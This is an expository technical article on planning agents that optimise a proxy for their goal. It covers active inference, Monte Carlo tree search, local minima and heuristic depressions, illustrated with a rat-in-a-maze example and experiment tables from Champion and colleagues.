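# Planning with an imperfect measure of the goal: local minima, deeper search and better preferences

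## How a planning agent uses a substitute for its goal

A model-based planning agent uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its possible actions, scores the plans it has considered, and acts on the best. Often it cannot compute how well a plan serves its real goal, so it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. For example, a rat in a maze might have the exit as its goal but sense only its straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls. The rat moves wherever this distance gets smaller, which works until it reaches a dead end with one wall between it and the exit. Any step back increases the distance, so the rat stays there. A place where no single step improves the score is called a local minimum.

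In *Branching Time Active Inference*, Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021) simulated this rat in mazes to study a planning method. The rat has five actions: up, down, left, right and idle. Moving into a wall has the same effect as idling. The rat senses its Manhattan distance to the exit, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the two cells. In one maze, its sensor has ten possible readings, from zero at the exit to nine at the start.

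### The maze as a decision problem

A state is the situation of the environment at one moment, which here is the cell the rat occupies. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. An observation is what the agent's sensors detect. The rat's observation does not determine its state, because many cells are the same distance from the exit. On open ground, for example, four cells are one step away and eight are two steps away. The cell is therefore a hidden state, which the agent must infer from its observations.

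Problems of this kind go by the name of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write a POMDP as a list of six elements,

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{E}, T),$$

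where $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states, observations and actions, $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition function, $\mathcal{E}$ gives the probability of each observation in each state, and $T$ is the last time step. Most textbooks add a reward function. Torresan and colleagues leave it out because the agents they study get their goals in another form, a preference distribution.

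Since the agent cannot see its state, it keeps a belief, a probability for every state it might be in. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the update that follows each action and observation:

$$q(s_t) \propto p(o_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, q(s_{t-1}).$$

The sum applies the transition model to the old belief, and the factor in front weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. In a small example from Champion, Bowman and Grześ, the sensor gives the correct reading with probability 0.9 and each of two wrong readings with probability 0.05. If a rat assigns probability 0.5 to each of two cells and then gets the reading that matches one of them, its belief in that cell rises to about 0.95.

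### Why plans stop short of the goal

With a model and a belief, an agent could in principle predict the outcome of every possible sequence of actions and choose the best. But $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions over $T$ steps make $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ sequences, which can be too many to evaluate. Champion, Bowman and Grześ built another task, with seven actions at each step, in which a good path and a trap look the same until the agent plans far enough ahead. The easy version requires planning three steps ahead, or 343 sequences, the medium version five steps, or 16,807, and the hard version eight steps, or 5,764,801. A standard program that evaluates every sequence took about 15 seconds on the easy version and almost 20 minutes on the medium one. On the hard version it used up the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory. The rat has only five actions, but over twenty moves they make about 95 trillion sequences.

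Many applications also leave little time to plan. Hernández and Baier (2014), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, report that video game companies allow on the order of one millisecond for the path-finding of all the characters in a game. A practical planner therefore evaluates a plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, called the planning horizon, and relies on an estimate for anything beyond it.

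The heuristic, $h(s)$, estimates the true cost-to-go, $h^*(s)$, which is the lowest cost of getting from state $s$ to the goal. In the search methods that Hernández and Baier study, the planner examines at most a fixed number of states around the agent. It then scores each state on the frontier, the set of states it has reached but not yet explored. The score is $g(s) + h(s)$, the cost of reaching the state plus the estimated cost of the rest. For example, a cell three steps away with an estimated remaining distance of five has a score of eight. The agent heads for the frontier state with the lowest score.

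For the rat, $h$ is the Manhattan distance. Walls can only lengthen a route, so $h(s) \le h^*(s)$ in every cell. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible. The Manhattan distance is also consistent, which means that it is zero at the goal and never falls by more than the cost of the step taken. A* search relies on admissibility to return a shortest path when it runs all the way to the goal. But neither property limits how far an estimate may lie below the true cost. For example, in the dead end beside the exit, $h$ may be 2 while the way round takes 20 steps.

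If $h$ equalled $h^*$ everywhere, an agent could follow a shortest path by looking only one step ahead. If its horizon always reached the exit, it would not need to estimate the distance remaining at the end of a plan. Real planners have an imperfect heuristic and a limited horizon, but improving either one can compensate for weakness in the other.

### Searching a tree of plans

A planner can also search further in some directions than in others. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on the plans that have looked best so far. It builds a tree in which the root is the present state, each branch is an action, and each node is the state that the actions above it would lead to. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle of four phases, which the algorithm repeats until its computational budget runs out. In the maze, the phases work as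 follows.

1. Select: starting from the root, the algorithm moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a node that has no children yet.
2. Expand: it adds the states that the rat's five actions would produce from there.
3. Evaluate: it gives each new node a cost.
4. Back up: it passes the cost of the best new node up the branch to the root and updates the averages and visit counts on the way.

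One pass through the four phases is a planning iteration. In the evaluation phase, the original algorithm plays random moves to the end of the game and records the result, so it needs no knowledge beyond the rules. This suits Go because its games end, but a rat that moves at random may take a very long time to find an exit. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks, describes the evaluation phase more broadly, as an estimate of the new nodes' value. The maze rat's planner likewise uses the proxy to score each new node directly from its predicted state and observation.

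The selection phase needs a rule for choosing between a branch that looks good and a branch that the search has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the usual one, UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In the form that Champion, Bowman and Grześ use, the algorithm selects the child $J$ with the largest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}_J = -\bar{g}_J + C_p \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_J}}.$$

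Here $\bar{g}_J$ is the average cost found so far through that child, $n$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $n_J$ is the number of visits to the child itself. A lower average cost raises the first term. The second term is larger for a child with fewer visits, and the constant $C_p$ sets its weight. Suppose a parent has 20 visits, its first child has 12 visits and an average cost of 2, and its second child has 2 visits and an average cost of 3. With $C_p = 1$ their values are about −1.50 and −1.78, so the search selects the first child, but with $C_p = 2$ the values are about −1.00 and −0.55, so it selects the second.

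When the iterations run out, the rat draws its actual move at random, with moves that have both a low cost and many visits the most likely to be drawn. It takes that one step, reads its sensor and plans again. Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021) note in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* that this kind of online planning can handle large problems, but its plans usually fall short of the best.

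With five actions, a search tree needs six expansions to include every two-step plan, 31 to include every three-step plan, and 156 to include every four-step plan. A budget of ten or twenty iterations therefore produces a tree that is complete to depth two and incomplete below that, with deeper branches where the scores looked promising. More iterations usually make the tree deeper, but which branches grow depends on the scores. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that UCT is statistically consistent, meaning that its estimates converge as samples accumulate. They converge on the values of whatever quantity the search samples, so when that quantity is a proxy, the guarantee applies to the proxy.

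### Goals as a distribution

The rat's planner takes its costs from active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience and describes how an agent perceives, acts and learns using a probabilistic model of its world. It represents the agent's goal with prior preferences instead of rewards. These preferences are a probability distribution over observations or states.

For the maze, Champion, Bowman and Grześ assign the ten distance readings values from 10, for a reading of zero, down to 1, for a reading of nine. They multiply each value by a constant $\gamma$, the precision, and turn the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Each step closer to the exit multiplies the preference by $e^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$, a reading of zero gets about 63 per cent of the probability, a reading of one gets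 about 23 per cent, and a reading of nine gets less than 0.01 per cent.

An active inference agent favours plans with low expected free energy. For a plan $\pi$ (the literature says "policy", which in this field usually means a fixed sequence of actions), the usual definition is a sum over the future steps $\tau$ of the plan:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \Big( \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o_\tau \mid \pi)\,\|\,V(o_\tau)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_\tau \mid \pi)}\,\mathrm{H}\big[P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} \Big).$$

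$Q$ is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts, and $V$ is the distribution it prefers. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the average of $\ln(Q/V)$ over the predicted outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Ambiguity is the expected uncertainty of the observations, measured as the entropy $\mathrm{H}$ of the sensor reading in each state, averaged over the states the plan is likely to visit.

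Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a second, T-shaped maze in which ambiguity matters. A reward lies in either the left or the right arm, an agent that enters an arm cannot leave it, and a sign at a separate cue location shows which arm holds the reward. At the cue location the cue reading is certain, so its entropy is zero. Anywhere else the two possible readings are equally likely, and the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A plan that passes through the cue location therefore has lower ambiguity. The agent needs the ambiguity term because, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, standard expected free energy scores fixed action sequences and does not represent how later actions would depend on later observations. The plan "cue location, then left arm" ends in the left arm whatever the sign shows, so the risk term does not reflect the benefit of being able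 to follow the sign.

In the rat's maze ambiguity does no such work. The sensor is equally noisy in every cell, so the term is the same for every plan of a given length. The definitions in fact lead to a simple result. If the rat is sure which cell a step will take it to, $Q(o)$ is just the sensor's distribution $P(o \mid s)$ for that cell. The risk then contains that distribution's entropy with a minus sign, the ambiguity contains it with a plus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is $-\sum_o Q(o) \ln V(o)$. Because $\ln V$ drops by $\gamma$ for each unit of distance $d$, the cost of the step is

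$$G_\tau = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_Q[d] + \text{constant}.$$

For all the machinery, the rat is minimising the Manhattan distance it expects to read. (When it is unsure of its cell, it also gets a bonus for readings that would tell it where it is.)

Expected free energy has more than one definition in the literature. Torresan and colleagues measure risk over states rather than observations, and add novelty terms for agents that are still learning their model. The maze rat has its model from the start, so it needs no novelty term. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) derives four common formulations from a single root definition, but under that definition an agent cannot have arbitrary preferences over observations, because those preferences must be compatible with the sensor. If a sensor is right only nine times in ten, no preference over cells implies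 a preference for reading zero with certainty. The choice of definition matters in the maze because a planner that scores states as well as observations can use preferences about particular cells as well as distances.

### Two meanings of "prior"

Active inference uses the word "prior" for two things. A belief prior is the probability the agent gives to each hidden state before it has looked, and a preference prior is the distribution of outcomes it wants. In the T-maze of van Oostrum and colleagues, the belief prior gives each arm a 0.5 probability of holding the reward. The preference prior gives a weight of 3 to a reward, 2 to no reward and 1 to a loss. When the agent sees a left sign at the cue location, its belief that the reward is in the left arm rises from 0.5 to 1, but the preference weights don't change.

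Champion, Bowman and colleagues explain that papers often write $P(o)$ both for the preferences and for the probability of an observation under the agent's model, which has encouraged confusion. The two quantities are unequal, since the model's probability changes as evidence comes in, while preferences usually stay fixed during a run. Anyone who applies Bayes' theorem to $P(o)$ can therefore make a mistake without noticing. To prevent this, they separate a forecast distribution from a target distribution. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021), a companion to the maze study, likewise separates three distributions: the prior belief, the posterior belief after observation, and the target, written $V$.

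Some theories of the brain merge beliefs and desires into a single predictive model. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* objects that the two have opposite directions of fit. An agent does well to adjust its beliefs to match the world, and does well when the world comes to match its desires. A planner can therefore get stuck because of its preferences, even if all its beliefs are true. The rat at the wall beside the exit can be certain which cell it is in and have a correct transition model that includes every wall, and another sensor reading would change nothing. It stays because its preferences rank that cell above every other cell its plans have reached.

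## Local minima and heuristic depressions

A small grid is enough to trap the rat. Put the exit at (0,0), the rat at (2,0) and walls at (1,0) and (1,1), on a grid with three rows, six columns and no negative coordinates. The Manhattan distance from a cell to the exit is then simply $x + y$:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
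| **y = 1** | 1 | wall | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **y = 0** | 0 (exit) | wall | 2 (rat) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The rat stands on a square with $h = 2$, and both of its open neighbours have $h = 3$. The shortest route to the exit takes six moves, so $h^* = 6$.

The rat's cell is a local minimum, which is a state $s$ other than the goal with $h(s') \ge h(s)$ for every state $s'$ one step away. Champion and colleagues define the term in the same way for their mazes. The definition depends only on the possible moves, the heuristic values and the goal, so (2,0) is a local minimum for every agent that uses this heuristic on this grid. Whether an agent gets stuck there depends on how far ahead it plans and how it scores its plans.

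### How far ahead the rat must look

The table follows the shortest way out, and compares the running total of the heuristic along it with the total for standing still.

| Step | Cell | $h$ | Total if the rat leaves | Total if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (2,2) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | (1,2) | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | (0,2) | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | (0,1) | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | (0,0) | 0 | 13 | 12 |
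| 7 | (0,0) | 0 | 13 | 14 |

Suppose the planner compares all plans of a given length and scores each by the heuristic value of its last cell. With a horizon of three steps, leaving takes the rat to a cell with value 3, while standing still keeps it on a cell with value 2, so it stays. With four steps, both plans end at 2 and tie. With five, leaving reaches a cell with value 1, so the rat leaves.

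If the planner adds up the heuristic over every step, as expected free energy adds up its costs, the higher values on the way to the exit count against leaving. At horizon 6, the plan to leave reaches the exit but totals 13, while standing still totals 12, so the rat stays. Replanning doesn't help, because the rat faces the same comparison after every turn it stands still. It leaves only at horizon 7, when leaving still totals 13 but standing still totals 14.

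Scoring only the last cell has its own drawback, because it can rate waiting as highly as leaving. At horizon 7, "wait one turn, then go" and "go now" both end at the exit, so an agent that replans after each move could pick the waiting plan every time and never set off. A small penalty for each step spent away from the exit breaks the tie, and the summed score already includes one.

The size of the wall matters too. Keep the rat against one side of the wall and the exit against the other, both in the bottom row. Let the wall's height be the number of rows it blocks and its thickness the number of columns. The horizons at which the rat first leaves are then:

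| Height | Thickness | Scoring the last cell | Adding up all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

For a wall of height $b$, the planner that scores only the last cell needs a horizon of $2b + 1$, whatever the thickness. The planner that adds up the scores of all steps needs a longer horizon, which grows roughly with the square of the height for a wall one column thick. A thicker wall shortens this horizon because the rat starts further from the exit, so each turn of standing still adds a larger penalty and the detour becomes the better plan sooner. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 plans of length five, but more than 244 million of length twelve.

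*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) measures the depth of such traps by their exit distance, the number of steps from a state to the nearest state that has the same heuristic value and a neighbour with a lower one. The path there may pass through states with higher values. From (2,0), the nearest such state is (0,2), four steps away. One more step brings the rat to a lower value, so the planner that scores the last cell needs a horizon of five.

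Hoffmann examined 30 standard families of planning problems. The heuristic was the length of the shortest plan if actions never undid anything. In 17 families, the exit distance from local minima stays below a fixed bound however large the problem gets, so a fixed amount of lookahead is enough to escape any local minimum. Thirteen of those families have no local minima. Mazes under the Manhattan distance have no such bound, because a taller wall increases the exit distance.

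### From a single cell to a region

The grid has only one local minimum, (2,0), but the problem affects other cells too. A rat that starts at (4,0) and always steps to a lower value walks straight into (2,0). *Moving Target Search with Intelligence* (Ishida, 1992) introduced the concept of a heuristic depression to describe the whole affected region.

The construction starts from a state whose value is no higher than those around it. It then adds neighbouring states one at a time, as long as no state in the region has a higher value than any state on its border. In the example, it begins with (2,0), adds the two cells with a 3, then adds (3,1) and (4,0), which have a 4, and stops with five cells. It cannot add (2,2), which also has a 4, because (1,2) would then be on the border with only a 3. It cannot add a cell with a 5 either, because (2,2) is on the border with a 4.

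Hernández and Baier object that Ishida's definition leaves out the distance from the inside of the region to its edge. The cell (5,0) has a value of 5, above the rim, so it lies outside Ishida's depression. But a rat there needs nine moves to reach the exit, five to (2,2) and four more from there. The estimate of 5 is therefore far too low, even though it is high compared with the neighbouring cells' values.

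They therefore propose the cost-sensitive heuristic depression. A connected region $D$ is one if

$$h(s) < k(s,s') + h(s')$$

for every state $s$ in $D$ and every state $s'$ outside $D$ that borders it. Here $k(s,s')$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $s$ to $s'$ that stays inside $D$ until its last step. In other words, every state in the region promises a cheaper trip to the goal than the agent would get by walking to any point on the border and trusting the estimate there. Read literally, the inequality also holds for the goal by itself, since $0 < 1 + 1$, so the definition is useful only for regions that leave the goal out.

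In the example, $D$ consists of the eight cells to the right of the wall in the two lower rows. The estimates are 4 too low for the four cells in the bottom row and 2 too low for the four in the middle row, regardless of their distance from the wall. The region ends at the top row because the estimates there are exactly right.

To see which definition better describes where agents waste their moves, Hernández and Baier traced an algorithm called LRTA* through two grids. LRTA* looks one step ahead, moves to the neighbour that seems best, and raises the estimate of the cell it leaves when that estimate turns out to be too low. Their smaller grid is the mirror image of the one above. In the coordinates used here, the agent first walks away from the exit along the bottom row to (5,0), returns along the middle row and drops back into (2,0), which takes eight moves. It then zigzags between the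 two rows as far as (5,1), for another ten:

(3,0), (3,1), (3,0), (4,0), (4,1), (4,0), (5,0), (5,1), (5,0), (5,1).

It moves back along the middle row to (2,1) in three moves, then goes over the wall and reaches the exit in five more. It takes 26 moves in total, when six would have been enough.

The agent visits each of the two cells beside the wall twice, counting its start as a visit, and each of the other six cells of the cost-sensitive depression three times. The second grid has seven columns on the agent's side of the wall instead of four, and the agent repeats the pattern there.

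| Columns on the agent's side | Cells in Ishida's depression | Cells in the cost-sensitive depression | Shortest way out | Moves by LRTA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| 7 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 44 |

The cost-sensitive depression grows with the wasted movement, but Ishida's depression stays the same size and so cannot predict it. This result depends on how the agent breaks ties. At (2,0) both neighbours have an estimate of 3, and the agent in these runs prefers to move sideways, away from the wall. If it preferred to move up, it would go from (2,0) to (2,1), to (2,2) and on to the exit in six moves, with the same heuristic and the same depression. The size of the region therefore indicates how many estimates may need correcting before the agent gets out, though an agent with lucky tie-breaking can skip most of them.

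### Plateaus, dead ends and loops

A plateau is a connected region where the heuristic has the same value. The rat's grid has none larger than a single cell, because each step changes the Manhattan distance by one. Other problems have many larger plateaus. In *When Gravity Fails*, Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz studied plateaus in Boolean satisfiability, where a program looks for true-or-false values of many variables that satisfy a list of clauses. The program flips one variable at a time, and its score is the number of unsatisfied clauses.

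If every state bordering a plateau has a higher value, the whole plateau is a local minimum. If some state on the plateau has a lower neighbour, the plateau is called a bench, and the program can leave it by moving across to that state and then down. The single-step definition misclassifies states in the interior of a bench as local minima, because they have no lower neighbour even though a way down exists a few level steps away. Where plateaus occur, the definition has to apply to the whole plateau.

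In problems with 100 variables, about 85 per cent of the plateaus with one unsatisfied clause that the search program reached were local minima. With 430 clauses, the median local minimum had 48 states, but 35 out of 900 had more than 1,000, and some had as many as 10,000. Benches tended to be much larger, and a few had so few exits that a program could spend a long time on them. A program can eventually leave a bench by continuing to search it, but it can leave a local minimum only by moving to a worse score.

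In planning, a dead end is a state from which the agent can never reach the goal, so $h^*$ is infinite. A blind alley in a maze is not a dead end in this sense, because a rat can walk back out. Hoffmann calls a dead end recognised if the heuristic is also infinite there, and unrecognised if the heuristic is finite. The trap in the seven-action task of Champion and colleagues is a dead end, since every action from it leads to a bad state.

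The two ideas overlap. Hoffmann proves that every region of unrecognised dead ends contains a local minimum. Among the states that an agent can still reach from such a dead end, at least one has the lowest heuristic value. That state is not the goal, and no state reachable from it has a lower value, so it lies on a local minimum and its exit distance is infinite. Looking further ahead can keep an agent from entering such a region, but no amount of search will get it out once it is inside.

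A local minimum is a feature of the heuristic that can cause a loop, which is a pattern of behaviour. Thomas and Ruml (2025), in *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search*, define a circulating set as a set of states that an agent revisits forever. If the agent in the rat's maze could not stand still, either by idling or by walking into a wall, it would have to leave (2,0), which has a heuristic value of 2. With a one-step horizon, it would move to a neighbouring cell with a value of 3, find that the lowest value nearby is the 2 at (2,0), and go back. The cell would still be a local minimum, but the agent would move in and out of it repeatedly instead of resting there.

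Removing the option of staying changes the search depth required. Shuttling scores 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, which is worse than a steady 2. The planner that adds up all steps therefore leaves at horizon 6, where leaving totals 13 and shuttling totals 15, instead of at horizon 7. Loops can also arise without a local minimum, for instance when an agent circles on a bench because it breaks ties badly.

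In machine learning, the phrase "local minimum" usually refers to training. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation functions*, notes that gradient descent is the continuous counterpart of always stepping to the lowest neighbouring value. Training a neural network applies gradient descent to the network's weights, and a local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. It is a fault in what the network has learned, while the rat's local minimum is a place in the maze. The procedure that updates the rat's beliefs also settles into a minimum of a quantity called free energy, but that minimum concerns what the rat believes about its position and doesn't indicate whether the position is a good one.

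### Random moves and a perfect heuristic

An agent that picks its moves at random may leave a local minimum by luck. Suppose it looks one step ahead and chooses each of the rat's five actions with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta h}$, where $h$ is the value of the cell the action leads to. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent favor cells with lower $h$ more strongly. From (2,0), three of the five actions leave it where it is. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that its next two moves take it straight up to (2,2) is about 1 in 150. With $\beta = 3$, it is about 1 in 28,000.

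On a finite grid where every move has a nonzero probability, the agent will eventually reach the exit. But each additional uphill step multiplies the odds against escape, so the agent can stay stuck behind a tall wall for longer than any experiment lasts. Champion and colleagues' rat also chooses its moves at random, and with shallow search it never got out. Randomness affects how long an agent stays in a local minimum, but not where the minima are.

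If the heuristic equals the true cost-to-go, and every step has a positive cost, there are no local minima. Take any state $s$ from which the agent can reach the goal, and let $s'$ be the next state on a cheapest path. The cost of that path is the cost $c$ of the first step plus the cost of the rest, so

$$h^*(s') = h^*(s) - c(s,s') < h^*(s).$$

Every such state therefore has a lower neighbour, and the cost-to-go drops by exactly the cost of the step (LaValle, *The discrete case*, 2020). The condition on costs matters because, if some steps were free, two neighbouring states could have the same $h^*$, and an agent that only compared values might move back and forth between them.

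A heuristic can have this property without being accurate. *Navigation functions* defines a navigation function as one that is zero at the goal, infinite exactly where the goal can't be reached, and has a lower neighbour everywhere else. In LaValle's example, the gate numbers in an airport terminal rise with distance from the exit. A traveller who walks towards lower numbers gets out, though the numbers don't measure the distance in any unit. Only the order of neighbouring values matters, so a much cruder estimate than the Manhattan distance might succeed at (2,0), where the Manhattan distance fails.

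An agent can move through a cost-sensitive depression without getting stuck. If $h$ is half of $h^*$ everywhere, an agent on a grid with equal step costs still follows a shortest path. Yet every estimate is too low, and the whole grid apart from the exit satisfies the inequality of Hernández and Baier. Their definition identifies regions where the heuristic is too low compared with the border, but an agent gets stuck only if the error also leads it in the wrong direction, as it does behind the wall.

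In a maze as small as the rat's, a program can compute $h^*$ for every cell by working outwards from the exit. This is impractical in general. As the course slides *Automated Planning* explain, a planner that could always compute $h^*$ quickly could also find an optimal plan quickly, and finding optimal plans is known to be hard.

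## The maze experiments: deeper search and preferences over hidden states

A planner that cannot compute $h^*$ can escape a local minimum by searching further ahead or by scoring the cells with information that the Manhattan distance leaves out. Champion and colleagues tried both on the maze rat.

The experiments used three mazes, A, B and C. In maze B the rat starts in a local minimum. The rat's preferences over the distance readings are again $C_O = \sigma(\gamma v)$, the softmax of the values $v$ multiplied by the precision $\gamma$. These runs used $\gamma = 2$, which gives a reading of zero a probability of about 86 per cent and a reading of one about 12 per cent.

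Champion and colleagues ran 100 simulations of maze B for each number of planning iterations. A run ended when the rat reached the exit or had taken 20 steps.

| Planning iterations per step | Runs that reached the exit | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.70 s |
| 15 | 0% | 1.03 s |
| 20 | 100% | 0.23 s |

With 10 or 15 iterations the rat never left its starting cell. The runs with 20 iterations took the least time because they ended when the rat reached the exit, while a stuck rat kept planning for all 20 steps.

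The success rate jumps from 0% to 100% because the rat's choices are almost deterministic. It draws each move with probability proportional to $e^{-100c}$, where $c$ is the move's average cost in the search tree. If two moves differ in average cost by only 0.1, the rat is about 22,000 times as likely to take the lower-cost one. The 100 runs are therefore close to one run repeated 100 times. They are good evidence that this rat escapes from this maze at 20 iterations, but only weak evidence about any other maze.

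The experiment varied the number of iterations, not the depth, and extra iterations can widen the tree instead of deepening it. The horizons in the previous section were calculated for a planner that compares every plan, so they don't convert into a number of iterations. A cleaner design would vary breadth and depth separately. *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark based on a game like Pong, does this by testing horizons of 20, 60 and 100 steps with the number of sampled plans fixed at 300.

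In mazes A and C, 10 iterations were enough for the rat to reach the exit in every run. Maze A has a local minimum too, but the rat does not start in it.

### Preferences over cells

The second remedy addresses a limit of the sensor. In the small grid of the previous section, the cells (2,0) and (0,2) are both at distance 2 from the exit, so they produce the same reading. But (2,0) is behind the wall, six moves from the exit, while (0,2) is only two moves from it. A preference over readings cannot rank one cell above the other, but a preference over hidden states can, because it applies to the cell itself.

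An identity that Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, derive shows what the extra preference contributes. If the preferences over readings are the ones that the preferences over cells imply, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s)\,\|\,V(s)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(o)\,\|\,V(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s \mid o)\,\|\,V(s \mid o)].$$

The left side is the risk over states, and the first term on the right is the risk over observations. The last term compares where the rat expects to be with where it prefers to be, among cells that give the same reading. Only this term distinguishes (2,0) from (0,2).

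Champion and colleagues set the two kinds of preference separately and added the two risks:

$$g^{\text{pcost}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s)\,\|\,V(s)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(o)\,\|\,V(o)].$$

They then drew a map of maze B by hand, grading each cell as good, medium or bad, and turned the grades $w$ into preferences with $C_S = \sigma(\gamma w)$. The new cost also drops the ambiguity term, so they ran a control with the same cost and equal preferences for all cells.

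| Planning iterations per step | Exit reached, all cells equal | Exit reached, hand-made map |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The control has the same success rates as the standard cost, so the improvement comes from the map. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment tested only three iteration budgets. The rat needs between 16 and 20 iterations without the map and between 11 and 15 with it, so the map reduces the number needed by anywhere from one to nine.

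The control matches the standard cost, here and in mazes A and C, because the ambiguity term it lacks is the same for every move in these mazes. The risk over states in the control is $\ln|\mathcal{S}|$ minus the entropy of the rat's predicted position. If the rat is sure where each move leads, this risk is also the same for every move, so both costs rank the moves in the same order.

### How much of the answer the map contains

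When the rat is sure of its next cell $s$, the cost of a step with the map simplifies to

$$g^{\text{pcost}} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[d] - w(s)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The map therefore corrects the heuristic cell by cell. Even a rough correction helps in the small grid. Let $w$ be 0 for the eight cells to the right of the wall in the two lower rows, and 2 for every other cell. The rat's cell is still a local minimum, but a shallower one. The planner that scores only the last cell now leaves at a horizon of three steps instead of five, and the planner that adds up all steps leaves at four instead of seven. Similarly, the rat in maze B needed less search with the map, but still needed some.

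A better map could remove the need for search. In the same grid, let $w$ be 0 for the four cells in the bottom row behind the wall, 2 for the four in the middle row, and 4 everywhere else. The corrected score $d - w$ then equals $h^* - 4$ in every cell, and the rat can walk to the exit by looking one step ahead. Three grades are enough to encode the complete solution, so success with a three-grade map is as much evidence of the designer's knowledge of the maze as of the planner's ability. Champion and colleagues acknowledge that the map adds extra knowledge, which a designer may not have. They did not test a map with mistakes. By the formula above, a map that gave high grades to a blind alley could create a new local minimum there.

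Designers sometimes have such knowledge. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) recommends preferences over hidden states when the transition model already represents known parts of the environment. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), preferences over observations require only snapshots of the environment in the right condition, which makes them easier to specify. But matching them is hard when the observations are as complex as images. The same paper suggests inferring the preferred states from the preferred observations. That would not help the rat at the wall, because a distance reading of 2 is equally good evidence for every cell at distance 2, and separating those cells requires information that the sensor does not provide.

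Preferences that grade the states on the way to the goal, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping, need not come from a person. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by which an agent starts with a preference for the goal alone and learns how desirable the other states are.

### A path that turns bad

In maze B the right route looks worse than staying. In the deep reward environment, a seven-action task from Champion and colleagues, the right and wrong paths look equally good at first. Five of the actions at the start lead immediately to a bad state with unpleasant observations. The other two each open a path of pleasant observations, and only one action at each step keeps the agent on the path. At the end of the shorter path every action leads to a bad state, while at the end of the longer one the observations stay pleasant from then on.

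In the easy version the two paths are 2 and 3 steps long, in the medium version 4 and 5, and in the hard version 7 and 9. Standard active inference ran out of memory on the hard version, but the tree search solved all three.

| Version | Planning iterations | Runs that took the right path | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 100% | 0.11 s |
| Medium | 10 | 100% | 0.19 s |
| Hard | 10 | 50% | 0.36 s |
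| Hard | 15 | 49% | 0.54 s |
| Hard | 20 | 100% | 0.84 s |

The tree search needs less memory because sequences that begin in the same way share the start of a branch, and the search never adds most branches to the tree. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $T$ steps, the standard method stores a belief for every step of every sequence, which takes on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T \times T \times |\mathcal{S}|$ numbers. The tree search stores on the order of $(K + t) \times |\mathcal{S}|$, where $K$ is the number of expansions and $t$ is the number of steps already taken.

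Twenty iterations were enough to deal with more than five million sequences because nearly every wrong action can be recognised immediately. Champion and colleagues compare the task to chess positions in which all legal moves but one lose quickly. To discover that the shorter path is a trap, the search has to expand the starting state and then every state on that path. Until then the two paths look the same, so it divides its iterations between them. By a rough count, a trap of length 7 takes 14 or 15 iterations to discover if the search wastes none on the five bad actions. A little waste would explain the failure at 15. The same count gives 8 or 9 for the medium version and 4 or 5 for the easy version, both within the budget of 10.

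The count also explains the 50 per cent success rate. An agent that cannot tell the paths apart picks one at random and is right half the time. Until its search is deep enough, the rat in maze B clearly prefers the wrong choice, so it fails every time.

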